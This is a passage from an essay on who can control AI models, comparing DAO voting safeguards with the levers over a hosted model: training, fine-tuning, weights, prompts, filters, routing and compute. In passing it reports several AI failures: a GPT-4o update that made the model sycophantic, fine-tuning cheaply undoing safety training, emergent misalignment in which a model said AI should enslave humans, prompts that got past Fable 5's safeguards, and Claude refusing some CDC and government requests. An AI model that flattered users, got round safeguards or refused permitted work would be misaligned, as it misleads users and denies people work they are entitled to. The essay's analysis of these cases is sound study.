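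Late-vote rules are meant to prevent last-minute surges like the one at Compound. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Compound's third proposal was far short of the 400,000-vote quorum until the last half hour, so the same rule would have given opponents two days to find about 50,000 more votes. Pahari and colleagues think the attack would probably have failed, and they are likely right, though this is an untested prediction. Lido allows only votes against a proposal on the final day. This stops a late surge in favor, but a large holder can still defeat a popular proposal at the last minute, when its supporters can no longer respond. Only these four of the 48 DAOs had any such protection. It is easy to add and doesn't change who holds power, but it works only if other members are watching.

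Delays have the same limitation. In March 2024, the lending DAO Hifi had a two-day timelock but no guardian, and three accounts each held more tokens than all its delegates combined could vote with. In October 2026, an attacker won control of Hifi in a last-minute vote and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). If the timelock was still in place, it did not prevent this. Opponents of the Compound proposal used their two days well, but they had an organized community and a security adviser who was already watching the proposer.

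A DAO can also limit how much an attacker gains from winning one vote. If no proposal may spend more than 5 percent of the treasury, an attacker needs several wins to empty it, and the first will alert everyone else. The cap also means that large honest projects need several votes. NounsDAO let a dissatisfied minority leave with its share of the treasury, which protects members even when they cannot outvote the majority. However, this works only for assets that can be divided, which excludes a lending service.

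ENS instead assigned the votes of 4 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals, which makes hostile proposals more expensive to pass without helping anyone pass their own. It then added a council with a veto. The post-mortem of the Compound vote praises both steps, but it was written by people from Blockful, the firm whose audit led to them.

Vetoes have the best record against buyers who already have the votes. The evidence is only a handful of cases, and Indexed Finance complicates it, but recent rescues also depended on a few people with powers that token voting was supposed to make unnecessary. After the Neutron attack, the companies that run the connected Cosmos Hub network halted it for about a day and moved some of the attacker's funds to a multisig they controlled. The month before, Binance said it had helped stop a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury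 with less than 48 hours to spare (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

Several of the best-tested defenses return power to a few people: veto holders, multisig signers, or the intermediaries that tend to emerge when tokens are locked. Late-vote extensions, spending limits and counting tokens in advance avoid this, but none of them can stop a patient buyer with a real majority.

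After the 2024 vote, Compound's members let a multisig veto malicious proposals, a power they would have to renew from time to time. *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025) says the group has eight signers and proposes paying each of them $1,500 a month. The veto expired on February 17, 2025, and nobody formally proposed renewing it until March 26, according to Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). It lapsed again that September.

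In February 2026, members approved Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which keeps the multisig's veto in place until February 28, 2030. The extension removes the gaps in protection, but also most of the pressure to seek members' consent again. The multisig's signers decide which proposals are malicious, so until the veto expires they could presumably cancel a proposal to remove them.

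## Which control points decide what a hosted model does

Compound's eight signers can cancel a proposal because a contract on the blockchain gives them a veto. Contracts also carry out on-chain votes. In the lending DAO's fee vote, the code in the winning proposal set the new fee. A vote cannot directly change a model on a company's servers in this way. A smart contract can record that 90 percent of users want the chatbot to stop writing political messages aimed at individual voters, but it cannot start a training run or replace the version that answers them.

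Aave's members had the same trouble with a trademark. A model adds a second problem, because no machine can directly execute what the users decided. The fee vote settles exactly what borrowers will pay, but after the chatbot vote, engineers still have to decide whether a fundraising letter to one donor counts and whether to enforce the ban through training, a system prompt or a filter. Two teams could carry out the vote in good faith and produce different chatbots. The result is also harder to check, because anyone can read a contract and see the new fee, but people mostly have to ask a chatbot many times to find out what it will write.

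Putting the model on a blockchain would solve the first problem in principle. But every computer in a network like Ethereum repeats every calculation, and a large model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, so this is impractical for now. Voters still have to rely on people and machines that somebody else controls to carry out their decisions.

### Training data, written rules and rewards

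Training starts with an enormous collection of text. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer's researchers choose the text, which affects what the model knows and how it writes. They also set the objectives, meaning the scores that training is meant to raise. The leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders see almost none of this.

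Changes to a model's base training are slow and expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of training the base model for its R1 system at about $5.6 million, and the later stage that taught it to reason at $294,000. But early changes also last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data. The model resisted relearning the subject even after retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of that material, though it could still use the information when someone pasted it into the prompt.

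If users won a vote to keep campaign letters out of the training data, they would have to wait for the next large training run and find auditors the company would allow to inspect the data. Even then, a campaign could paste an old letter into the prompt as a template.

The company's specification is a natural target for public-input processes because the company can rewrite it in an afternoon and, if it is public, anyone can read the result. But a change to the specification doesn't affect the model until someone trains the model on it or puts it in a prompt. To control what the model does, a binding vote on the text would also have to require the company to train or prompt the model with it.

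Fine-tuning, a further round of training on far fewer examples, shapes much of what a hosted model does. In one common method, the model writes several answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning can be quick and cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

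Fine-tuning can pull a model far from its specification. OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, meaning not to flatter users or agree with everything. But on April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

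A toy version shows how little it takes. Let the total reward for an answer be

*R* = *M* + *wT*,

where *M* is the main reward, *T* is the score from users' ratings, and *w* is how much the ratings count. An honest answer gets *M* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.5, and a flattering one gets *M* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.9. The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. If an engineer raises *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, training starts to favor flattery, and nobody outside the company can see the number that changed.

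A user vote against sycophancy would have added nothing, since the Spec already had a rule against it. User ratings were a kind of mass vote, and an unusually binding one because they went straight into training. But users rated single answers and were never asked whether they wanted a model that flattered everyone. To control fine-tuning, a governing body would need a say over the reward signals and the tests that a new version must pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its test scores were good and users in a trial liked it.

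### Custody of the weights

DeepSeek gave up sole control of R1 in January 2025, when it published the weights under a license that let people alter them. R1 tended to dodge questions that are sensitive in China, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or to repeat the government's position. Perplexity, an American search company, released a retrained version within a month. According to its *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, along with factual answers. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it had removed the censorship without weakening the model's reasoning.

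DeepSeek could not stop this. Perplexity, for its part, could not change what DeepSeek's own app said about Tiananmen Square.

The comparison with DAOs is too pessimistic on this point. Unlike treasury funds, model weights can be used by two factions at once, so a minority that loses a vote can leave with a complete copy. It would still need a server with several high-end chips to run a model like R1, whose 671 billion weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes.

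Most leading American companies keep their best models' weights on their own systems, where outsiders cannot see who has access or whether the weights have changed. To have power over the weights, a community must hold something the company needs, such as part of the key that decrypts them. A promise to consult users before changing the weights would not be enough.

### Prompts, filters and tools

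The system prompt is the fastest way to change a model's behavior, because an edit applies to every later conversation.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had repeated trouble with the prompts of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody edited the prompt of the version that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its code review. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and it started publishing Grok's prompts.

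Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI said an update on July 7 had activated old code with instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. The instructions were live for 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause.

In May, one person could change Grok's prompt, just as the holder of a single private key can rewrite some DAO contracts. Publishing the prompts was an improvement, but outsiders cannot tell from a published file whether the servers use it or add other instructions. xAI could require four of seven people, some from outside the company, to approve every edit. This rule would be binding only if the servers loaded nothing but approved prompts, and xAI's own engineers maintain the servers and could remove that restriction.

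Filters check requests and answers for forbidden content and block it. A filter is often a small AI model called a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that stop its Fable 5 model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, because this leaves fewer gaps for attackers.

The users who banned political messages would face the same tradeoff. Suppose the chatbot gets a million requests a day and 1,000 of them ask for the forbidden messages. A filter that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else would stop 990 forbidden requests and 9,990 innocent ones, so about ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes. Whoever sets the filter's threshold decides whether that is acceptable, and so makes much of the policy that the vote was supposed to settle.

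Routing determines which model gets a request, so a company that controls it can easily evade a vote about one model's behavior by sending the relevant requests to another. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a ChatGPT conversation about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model for a single message. Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected. ChatGPT would tell them which model was active only if they asked.

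Tools and permissions determine what a model can do besides write. A chatbot can send the political messages it drafts only if it has access to a mailing list. Operators grant these permissions, sometimes with the user's consent, and can usually withdraw them quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of a page on request, which could let users get around paywalls. Users noticed at once because a feature had disappeared, but they are much less likely to notice a narrower change, such as letting the model read a database but not write to it. To give voters real control over tools, a vote would have to determine which ones the servers let the model use.

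### Keys, retirement and computing power

A company that hosts a model can withdraw access to it within minutes. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic cofounder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A DAO that builds its product on a rented model can lose access in the same way, however well its members vote. It would need a contract that limits the grounds for a cutoff and requires enough notice to move elsewhere.

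The hosting company also decides which version of a model users get under a given name, and when to stop running it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name. It did not announce the update that made the model sycophantic in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were attached to the old model and protested. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get it back, and he also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. By then OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying users and made another model the default, and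 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

The protests kept GPT-4o available for another six months. But OpenAI had never published the weights, so users could not run the model themselves. Their demand was also harder to enforce than a ban on political messages, because a company can obey a ban by not doing something, but it must keep spending money on machines and staff to keep an old model running. A vote to save a model would therefore have to commit the company to that spending. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes a revival possible but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for one.

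The last control point is the supply of chips, data centers and electricity. A cloud company can stop hosting a customer, as Amazon did with the social network Parler in January 2021, taking it offline for about a month. The Decentralization Research Center, which mapped almost thirty alternatives to concentrated AI in October 2026, found working systems everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the training of the most advanced models. A community content with a modest model can buy its own processors, as Te Hiku Media did, but one that wants to train a leading model will depend on a few suppliers that are not bound by its vote.

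| Control point | Usual holder | Time to change behavior | What outsiders can see | What a vote would have to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and objectives | Developer's researchers | Months | Almost nothing | Data and goals of the next training run |
| Written specification | Developer's policy staff | No effect by itself | The text, if published | Training and tests based on the text |
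| Fine-tuning and rewards | Developer's training staff | Days to weeks | Changed answers | Reward signals and release tests |
| Custody of weights | Developer, or anyone if published | Weeks, with retraining | Public releases, but not private copies | Access to the weights, or a copy |
| System prompt | Operator's engineers | Minutes | The text, if published | Who can edit it and what the servers load |
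| Filters and routing | Hosting company | Minutes to weeks | Some notices, rarely thresholds | Thresholds and the choice of model |
| Tools and permissions | Operator, partly the user | Minutes | Missing or new features | Which tools the servers allow |
| Inference keys | Hosting company | Minutes | Lost access | Grounds and notice for a cutoff |
| Updates and retirement | Hosting company's managers | About a day | Announced changes | Which version runs, and a budget |
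| Computing supply | Cloud companies and chip makers | At once if a host withdraws | Outages | Leases, or ownership of machines |

### How Washington switched off two models

Governments can influence several of these control points without holding any of them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defense. On June 12, it received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce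 Department.

The order left Americans free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government worried that attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It complied, but objected that the letter gave no specifics and that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

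On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more innocent coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

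The government could only stop the service, and it used that power to get changes in how the service behaved. It never directly changed the weights, the prompt or the filters. It had considerable leverage because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could have cast doubt on the sale. Chief executive Dario Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so it took a legal order to get the model withdrawn.

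Someone could call this successful collective control, since an elected government acts for its citizens. It meets the first test of control because the government prevailed against the key holder's wishes. Anthropic still had to turn off the models itself, but it had little legal choice and could not lawfully turn them back on alone. The weakness is that citizens never voted on the order and, without a published explanation, could not judge whether it was justified. Even a unanimous vote by Fable 5's users to keep it would have made no difference.

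### What a supplier can do after delivery

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had the opposite worry, that Anthropic could interfere with models the military was already using. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. According to an internal memo, Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations.

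Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that theory on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the department or a contractor. The delivered weights don't change on their own. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, so it has no technical means of enforcing its ban on surveillance.

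That left the developer, much like the chatbot's users, with a written rule while someone else ran the machine. If Anthropic found out that the department had broken the rule, it could go to court or decline to supply the next model.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into the model that had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

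The two courts were applying different laws to two separate designations, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief. Their accounts of the technology are more compatible than their conclusions. Lin asked whether Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered. The appeals court was more concerned with what Anthropic had put into the model before delivery. A supplier with no access to a customer's copy can still have determined, through training, which requests that copy will refuse.

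Lin's record includes an example from 2025 that involved commercial Claude, not the military's version. Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to resolve the problem.

The judges disagreed about the government's motives. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, while the appeals court found they had acted because of a contract term they considered essential. Both rulings stood after the September decision. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

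Lin found that the Pentagon could run its copy of the model without fear of a remote shutdown, test each new version and refuse the ones it disliked. A cooperative with its own copy and servers could do the same. But unless it also had the right and the means to retrain the model, it could only keep the version it had or take what the supplier offered next.

### Which control points override the others

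Some of these powers can only stop a model, while others can change what it does. Governments, chip suppliers and whoever issues the keys can stop a model entirely, however it was trained, but none of them can directly make it write a better answer. The Fable 5 episode shows that they may get changes by bargaining.

Among the powers that change behavior, the order is roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

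1. Updates and routing, because they determine which model answers in the first place.
2. Custody of the weights together with the ability to retrain them.
3. Filters and tool permissions, which can block an answer or an action whatever the model was inclined to do.
4. The system prompt, which can change a model's habits a great deal but may fail against trained refusals or a filter.
5. The written specification, which yields to all of the others.

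Training data is hard to rank among the control points. It has deep effects that later changes may not remove, but whoever controls updates can replace the whole model.

The sycophancy affair involved most of these control points within a few days. The Model Spec prohibited flattery, but new training rewards overrode that rule. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem but not its cause. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and removed the cause by replacing the weights.

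Control over updates is a hosted model's closest equivalent to a smart contract's upgrade key. Even if the chatbot's users won binding authority over the specification and the system prompt, the company could leave both untouched and send political requests to another model. If the users could have only one power, they should probably ask for the right to approve whatever goes live, including prompts, filters and routing rules.

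That right would still be a veto. Users could block a bad version but could not make the company build a good one. It would also slow down repairs. OpenAI replaced the flattering model within days, and a week-long vote would have left it in place longer. Users would need an emergency procedure and someone they trusted to use it. DAOs came to have guardians for the same reason.

These control points don't give anyone exact control, including the company. OpenAI had every control point on the list except its outside computing supply, and it still released a model it didn't want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began praising Nazis and saying that AI should enslave humans on questions unrelated to code, which nobody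 had trained it to do. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of these questions.

Filters are imprecise too, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards. So even if the chatbot's users won every vote and held every key, they would still have to test each new version to see whether it had stopped writing the messages.

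## What token votes decide in AI projects

Several AI projects let token holders vote, mostly on who gets paid, how to spend a shared fund, or which organizations belong to the project. Few of these votes can change how a model behaves. Bittensor, whose token was the most valuable of any AI project's in May 2026, had no on-chain voting that summer.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a blockchain with its own token, TAO. It doesn't run one model of its own. It divides newly created TAO among 128 subnets, each of which is a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or generating images. Whoever creates a subnet decides what the work is and how to score it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how payment works:

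1. Miners do the work on their own computers.
2. Validators send them tasks and score the results by the subnet's rules.
3. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake (locked tokens).
4. The subnet pays out new tokens. Under the standard split, miners got 41 percent, validators 41 percent and the subnet's owner 18 percent.

People who own TAO but don't want to run anything can stake it with a validator. They get part of the validator's earnings, and the validator's scores count for more.

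Suppose three validators have 60, 25 and 15 percent of the stake, and they score a miner 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.2, because the largest validator has more than half of the stake. The blockchain cuts higher scores to the median, so the miner gets 0.2. If the three had equal stakes, the median would be 0.8 and the miner would get (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Cutting scores to the median stops a small group of validators from inflating the scores of miners they favor, but it also lets a validator with most of the stake hold down any miner's pay.

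The subnet's owner writes the scoring rules, and TAO holders don't vote on them. These rules can influence which models miners offer, because payment works a little like the reward signal in fine-tuning. If validators took points off for political messages aimed at individual voters, miners would have a reason to offer models that refused to write them. But miners run their own models and can leave if they dislike the rules.

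TAO holders influence how much new TAO each subnet gets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided this. Then an upgrade called Dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own token, which people buy with TAO. At first, a subnet's share of new TAO was its token's price divided by the sum of all subnet tokens' prices (Maymin 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). With three subnets whose tokens were priced at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 TAO, the first would get half. In late 2025 Bittensor switched to a formula based on how much TAO people moved into and out of each subnet, and in July 2026 it went back to one based on price. Under either formula, holders can influence the shares by buying and selling subnet tokens, but they had no vote on the July change.

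### Who has the stake

Lui and Sun measured stake in all 64 subnets active at the time, using daily records on 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have some interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their choice of measure is a bigger problem. Like the Gini coefficient, a percentage of wallets makes stake look more concentrated whenever more small wallets join, and most of these wallets belonged to miners, who join to do work and need little stake. Some subnets also had more than 10,000 wallets in the data. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, puts the limit at 256 participants per subnet, so most of those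 wallets had presumably left.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is less sensitive to this. Half of the subnets had an HHI below 0.09, which is half the antitrust threshold of 0.18 and about what 11 equal holders would produce. Eleven holders are still a small group to decide everyone's pay, but votes in the average DAO are much more concentrated.

Lui and Sun also found that pay followed stake more closely than performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets. For miners, the correlation between rewards and how far validators trusted their work was only 0.10 to 0.30. Trust measures agreement among validators rather than quality, but the weak correlation suggests that payments gave only imprecise control over what miners' models did.

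Dynamic TAO took effect the day after these data end, and later figures measure different things. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that on May 1, 2026, people had staked 21.3 percent of TAO in particular subnets and 49.6 percent in the root network, which then paid a return from all subnets. So people were using only about a fifth of TAO to express a view on which subnets deserved money. In many subnets, 20 to 50 holders owned most of the tokens in circulation. In April, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of the rewards meant for miners, so those rewards couldn't influence anyone's model. Gaspar owns a company that sells Bittensor data and discloses that he would gain from more interest in the network, which makes these unflattering numbers more credible.

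### Who could change the rules

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, which ran three leading subnets on Bittensor, announced that it was leaving the network. It had recently trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, with more than 70 independent contributors. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor cofounder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, disabling its infrastructure, removing its power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to pressure it. Dare also said that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate, the three people who approve upgrades, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre". Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours.

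"I do not have the ability to suspend emissions [new tokens]," Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which were not running, as any holder could. Under the formula in force at the time, sales reduced a subnet's share of new TAO, so a large holder could cut its payments without any special key. Steeves said his sales were small, less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

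A roadmap that Bittensor (2026) last edited in February describes the Triumvirate as a two-of-three multisig of developers chosen by the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network. They held sudo, an admin key that can replace the blockchain's software, and using it required two of the three signatures. Any two of them could therefore change how Bittensor paid people.

It is less certain that Steeves had that much influence. Unchained reports that a site called Tao Papers, citing whistleblowers, traced 38 of 41 upgrades to infrastructure he controlled. The other two signers allegedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion, though they may have discussed the changes privately first. Gaspar thinks Steeves dispelled many of Covenant's allegations, but Steeves's denials were about his own actions and did not address the power of the three keys.

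Large validators once had a formal check on that power. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a Senate of top validators had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by majority. A seat required more than 2 percent of the network's stake. By July 2026 Bittensor had removed the Senate from its software. Bittensor's *Governance* states, "There is no on-chain voting today."

### What changed after Covenant left

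Steeves said in April that he could not suspend payments. Less than seven weeks later, the Triumvirate had a switch to suspend them. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week* described the switch as new, which fits his denial. In *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (2026), a developer called unconst proposed removing subnet owners' access to the switch so that only the Triumvirate could use it. Bittensor's published code now includes that restriction.

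The switch stops new TAO from entering the pool that backs a subnet's token. Miners and validators still earn the token, but it will probably be worth less. According to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters*, Steeves listed four targets:

- subnets that destroyed all of their miners' rewards and had no plan to bring miners in
- subnets that passed the rewards to their own keys
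- abandoned subnets
- subnets that gamed the payment formula

These are sensible reasons to cut off a subnet. But Travis Millott, a committed Bittensor supporter who posts as Tao Templar, objected that nobody could control the people using the switch and that it had no expiry date. Steeves described the switch as temporary. By July it was off by default for every new subnet, according to Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled*. Anyone could still start one, but it would receive no new TAO until the key holders turned the switch on.

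Holders can easily check exactly what an upgrade will do, but they can't reject it. The notice for the July upgrade, Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)*, explains that an automated key submits the new software and the Triumvirate approves it. Anyone can build the same software from the published code and compare the two byte for byte. Holders can't stop an upgrade by refusing to process it either, because only approved operators produce blocks. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* confirms that owning TAO doesn't make someone an approved operator.

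Bittensor plans to add a check. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), about 20 selected people could make proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve them. The owners of the 16 top subnets and the 16 top validators would then have one to two days to object. The change would take effect automatically unless at least 51 percent of them voted no, which means 17 votes if 32 different people fill the seats. Not voting would in effect help the proposal pass.

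This is weaker than the February roadmap's plan, which would have let either group of 16 cancel a proposal alone with nine votes. Each group could also have replaced one Triumvirate member every six months. In the August version, changing the Triumvirate's membership requires a proposal that the Triumvirate must first approve.

In May, Steeves promised that the new system would arrive in the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The system does not appear in Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists network upgrades up to October 2026 and two more marked as upcoming.

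### Taking over a subnet

Token holders did gain one substantial power. As Arbos (2026) explains in *The V431 Upgrade*, since July they can take a subnet away from its owner by locking up its tokens. The subnet must be more than a year old. A permanent lock of *m* tokens builds up a score called conviction, which after *t* days is roughly

*m*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/43)).

The account with the highest score becomes the owner once scores reach a set threshold. In July, all accounts' combined scores had to reach 10 percent of the subnet's tokens. In August, Bittensor changed the rule to require 18 percent from a single account. A challenger who locks 24 percent reaches that threshold after about 60 days, while one who locks exactly 18 percent never quite reaches it. The current owner's locks count in full immediately.

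Holders can credit their locked tokens to another account, so a group can pool its tokens to install a new owner. This is the closest Bittensor comes to a binding collective decision, because the software carries it out. A change of owner may also affect models, because the owner publishes the scoring rules and, since October, can change how rewards are split. But validators run the scoring program on their own machines and would have to adopt the new version. The Triumvirate can also change the threshold, as the upgrades in July and August showed.

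### Botto and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Votes have a more direct effect on Botto, an AI artist that the German artist Mario Klingemann launched with a team of developers in 2021. Its software makes thousands of images a week and selects a few hundred, and token holders vote on which one to sell. Their votes also help train the model that selects future images, so they change what Botto produces next.

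Botto's voters have more influence over its images than over the organization that makes them. Their votes affect the images because they go into training as a reward signal, like the ratings in OpenAI's sycophancy affair. But voters choose only among images that the software has already selected, and the developers decide which image generators to use and how much the votes count. Decisions about Botto's money and rules are made off-chain, and the signers of a multisig wallet have to carry them out.

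In 2024 three AI projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, agreed to combine their tokens under the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Holders of Fetch.ai's and SingularityNET's tokens approved the merger by vote, and people could then exchange their old tokens at a fixed rate. The vote was about a currency and a partnership, and did not give holders a say over the training data, weights or prompts of any model.

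In October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation decided on its own to withdraw from the alliance and give up its board seats, without a vote of all the alliance's token holders. Most of Ocean's tokens had already been exchanged for Fetch.ai's, and the withdrawal did not reverse those exchanges. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of converting tokens meant for its community and selling many of them, which Ocean denied. The transfers were visible on the blockchain, but that record could not be used to determine what the foundation had been entitled to do with the tokens.

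### ALI: votes that are binding on paper

AI Protocol, a platform for AI characters and agents, promises more than the others. Until January 2026, only its developers could put proposals to a vote. AI Protocol's *Phase 3 of Progressive Decentralization* extended that right to anyone with at least 10 million ALI, the platform's token, and declared that the results would be "binding on the Protocol".

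The proposal passed with 14.29 million ALI in favor and none against, in a vote that closed the day after it opened. The minimum holding needed to make a proposal equals 70 percent of all the tokens voted, so a single large holder could make a proposal and come close to matching the entire vote.

The vote took place on Snapshot, so it could not change any software by itself. The proposal doesn't name anyone who must carry out the results of future votes, or specify what happens if they refuse. The developers may well honor every vote, but calling the votes "binding" doesn't give members a way to overrule the developers.

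ALI holders have also voted on matters other than money. They approved a constitution and guidelines for responsible AI, and voted to remove AI characters that broke the constitution. Removing a character stops people from using it on the platform but doesn't alter the underlying model, and whoever runs the platform could presumably restore the character.

The four tests give different results for different decisions within the same project:

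| Decision | Against key holders' wishes? | Takes effect without them? | Can they reverse it alone? | Can outsiders check? | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor: money for subnets | Yes, unless the switch is off | Yes, once the switch is on | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through pay |
| Bittensor: subnet takeovers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an upgrade | Yes | Possible, through scoring rules |
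| Bittensor: upgrades | No vote | No | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through pay |
| Botto: images | Among those offered | No, developers run the software | Probably | Partly | Direct |
| Botto: funds and rules | Yes | No, signers must act | Usually | Mostly | Mostly none |
| Alliance: token merger | Only yes or no to a deal | Partly, through token exchanges | Members can leave | Transfers, but not every owner | None |
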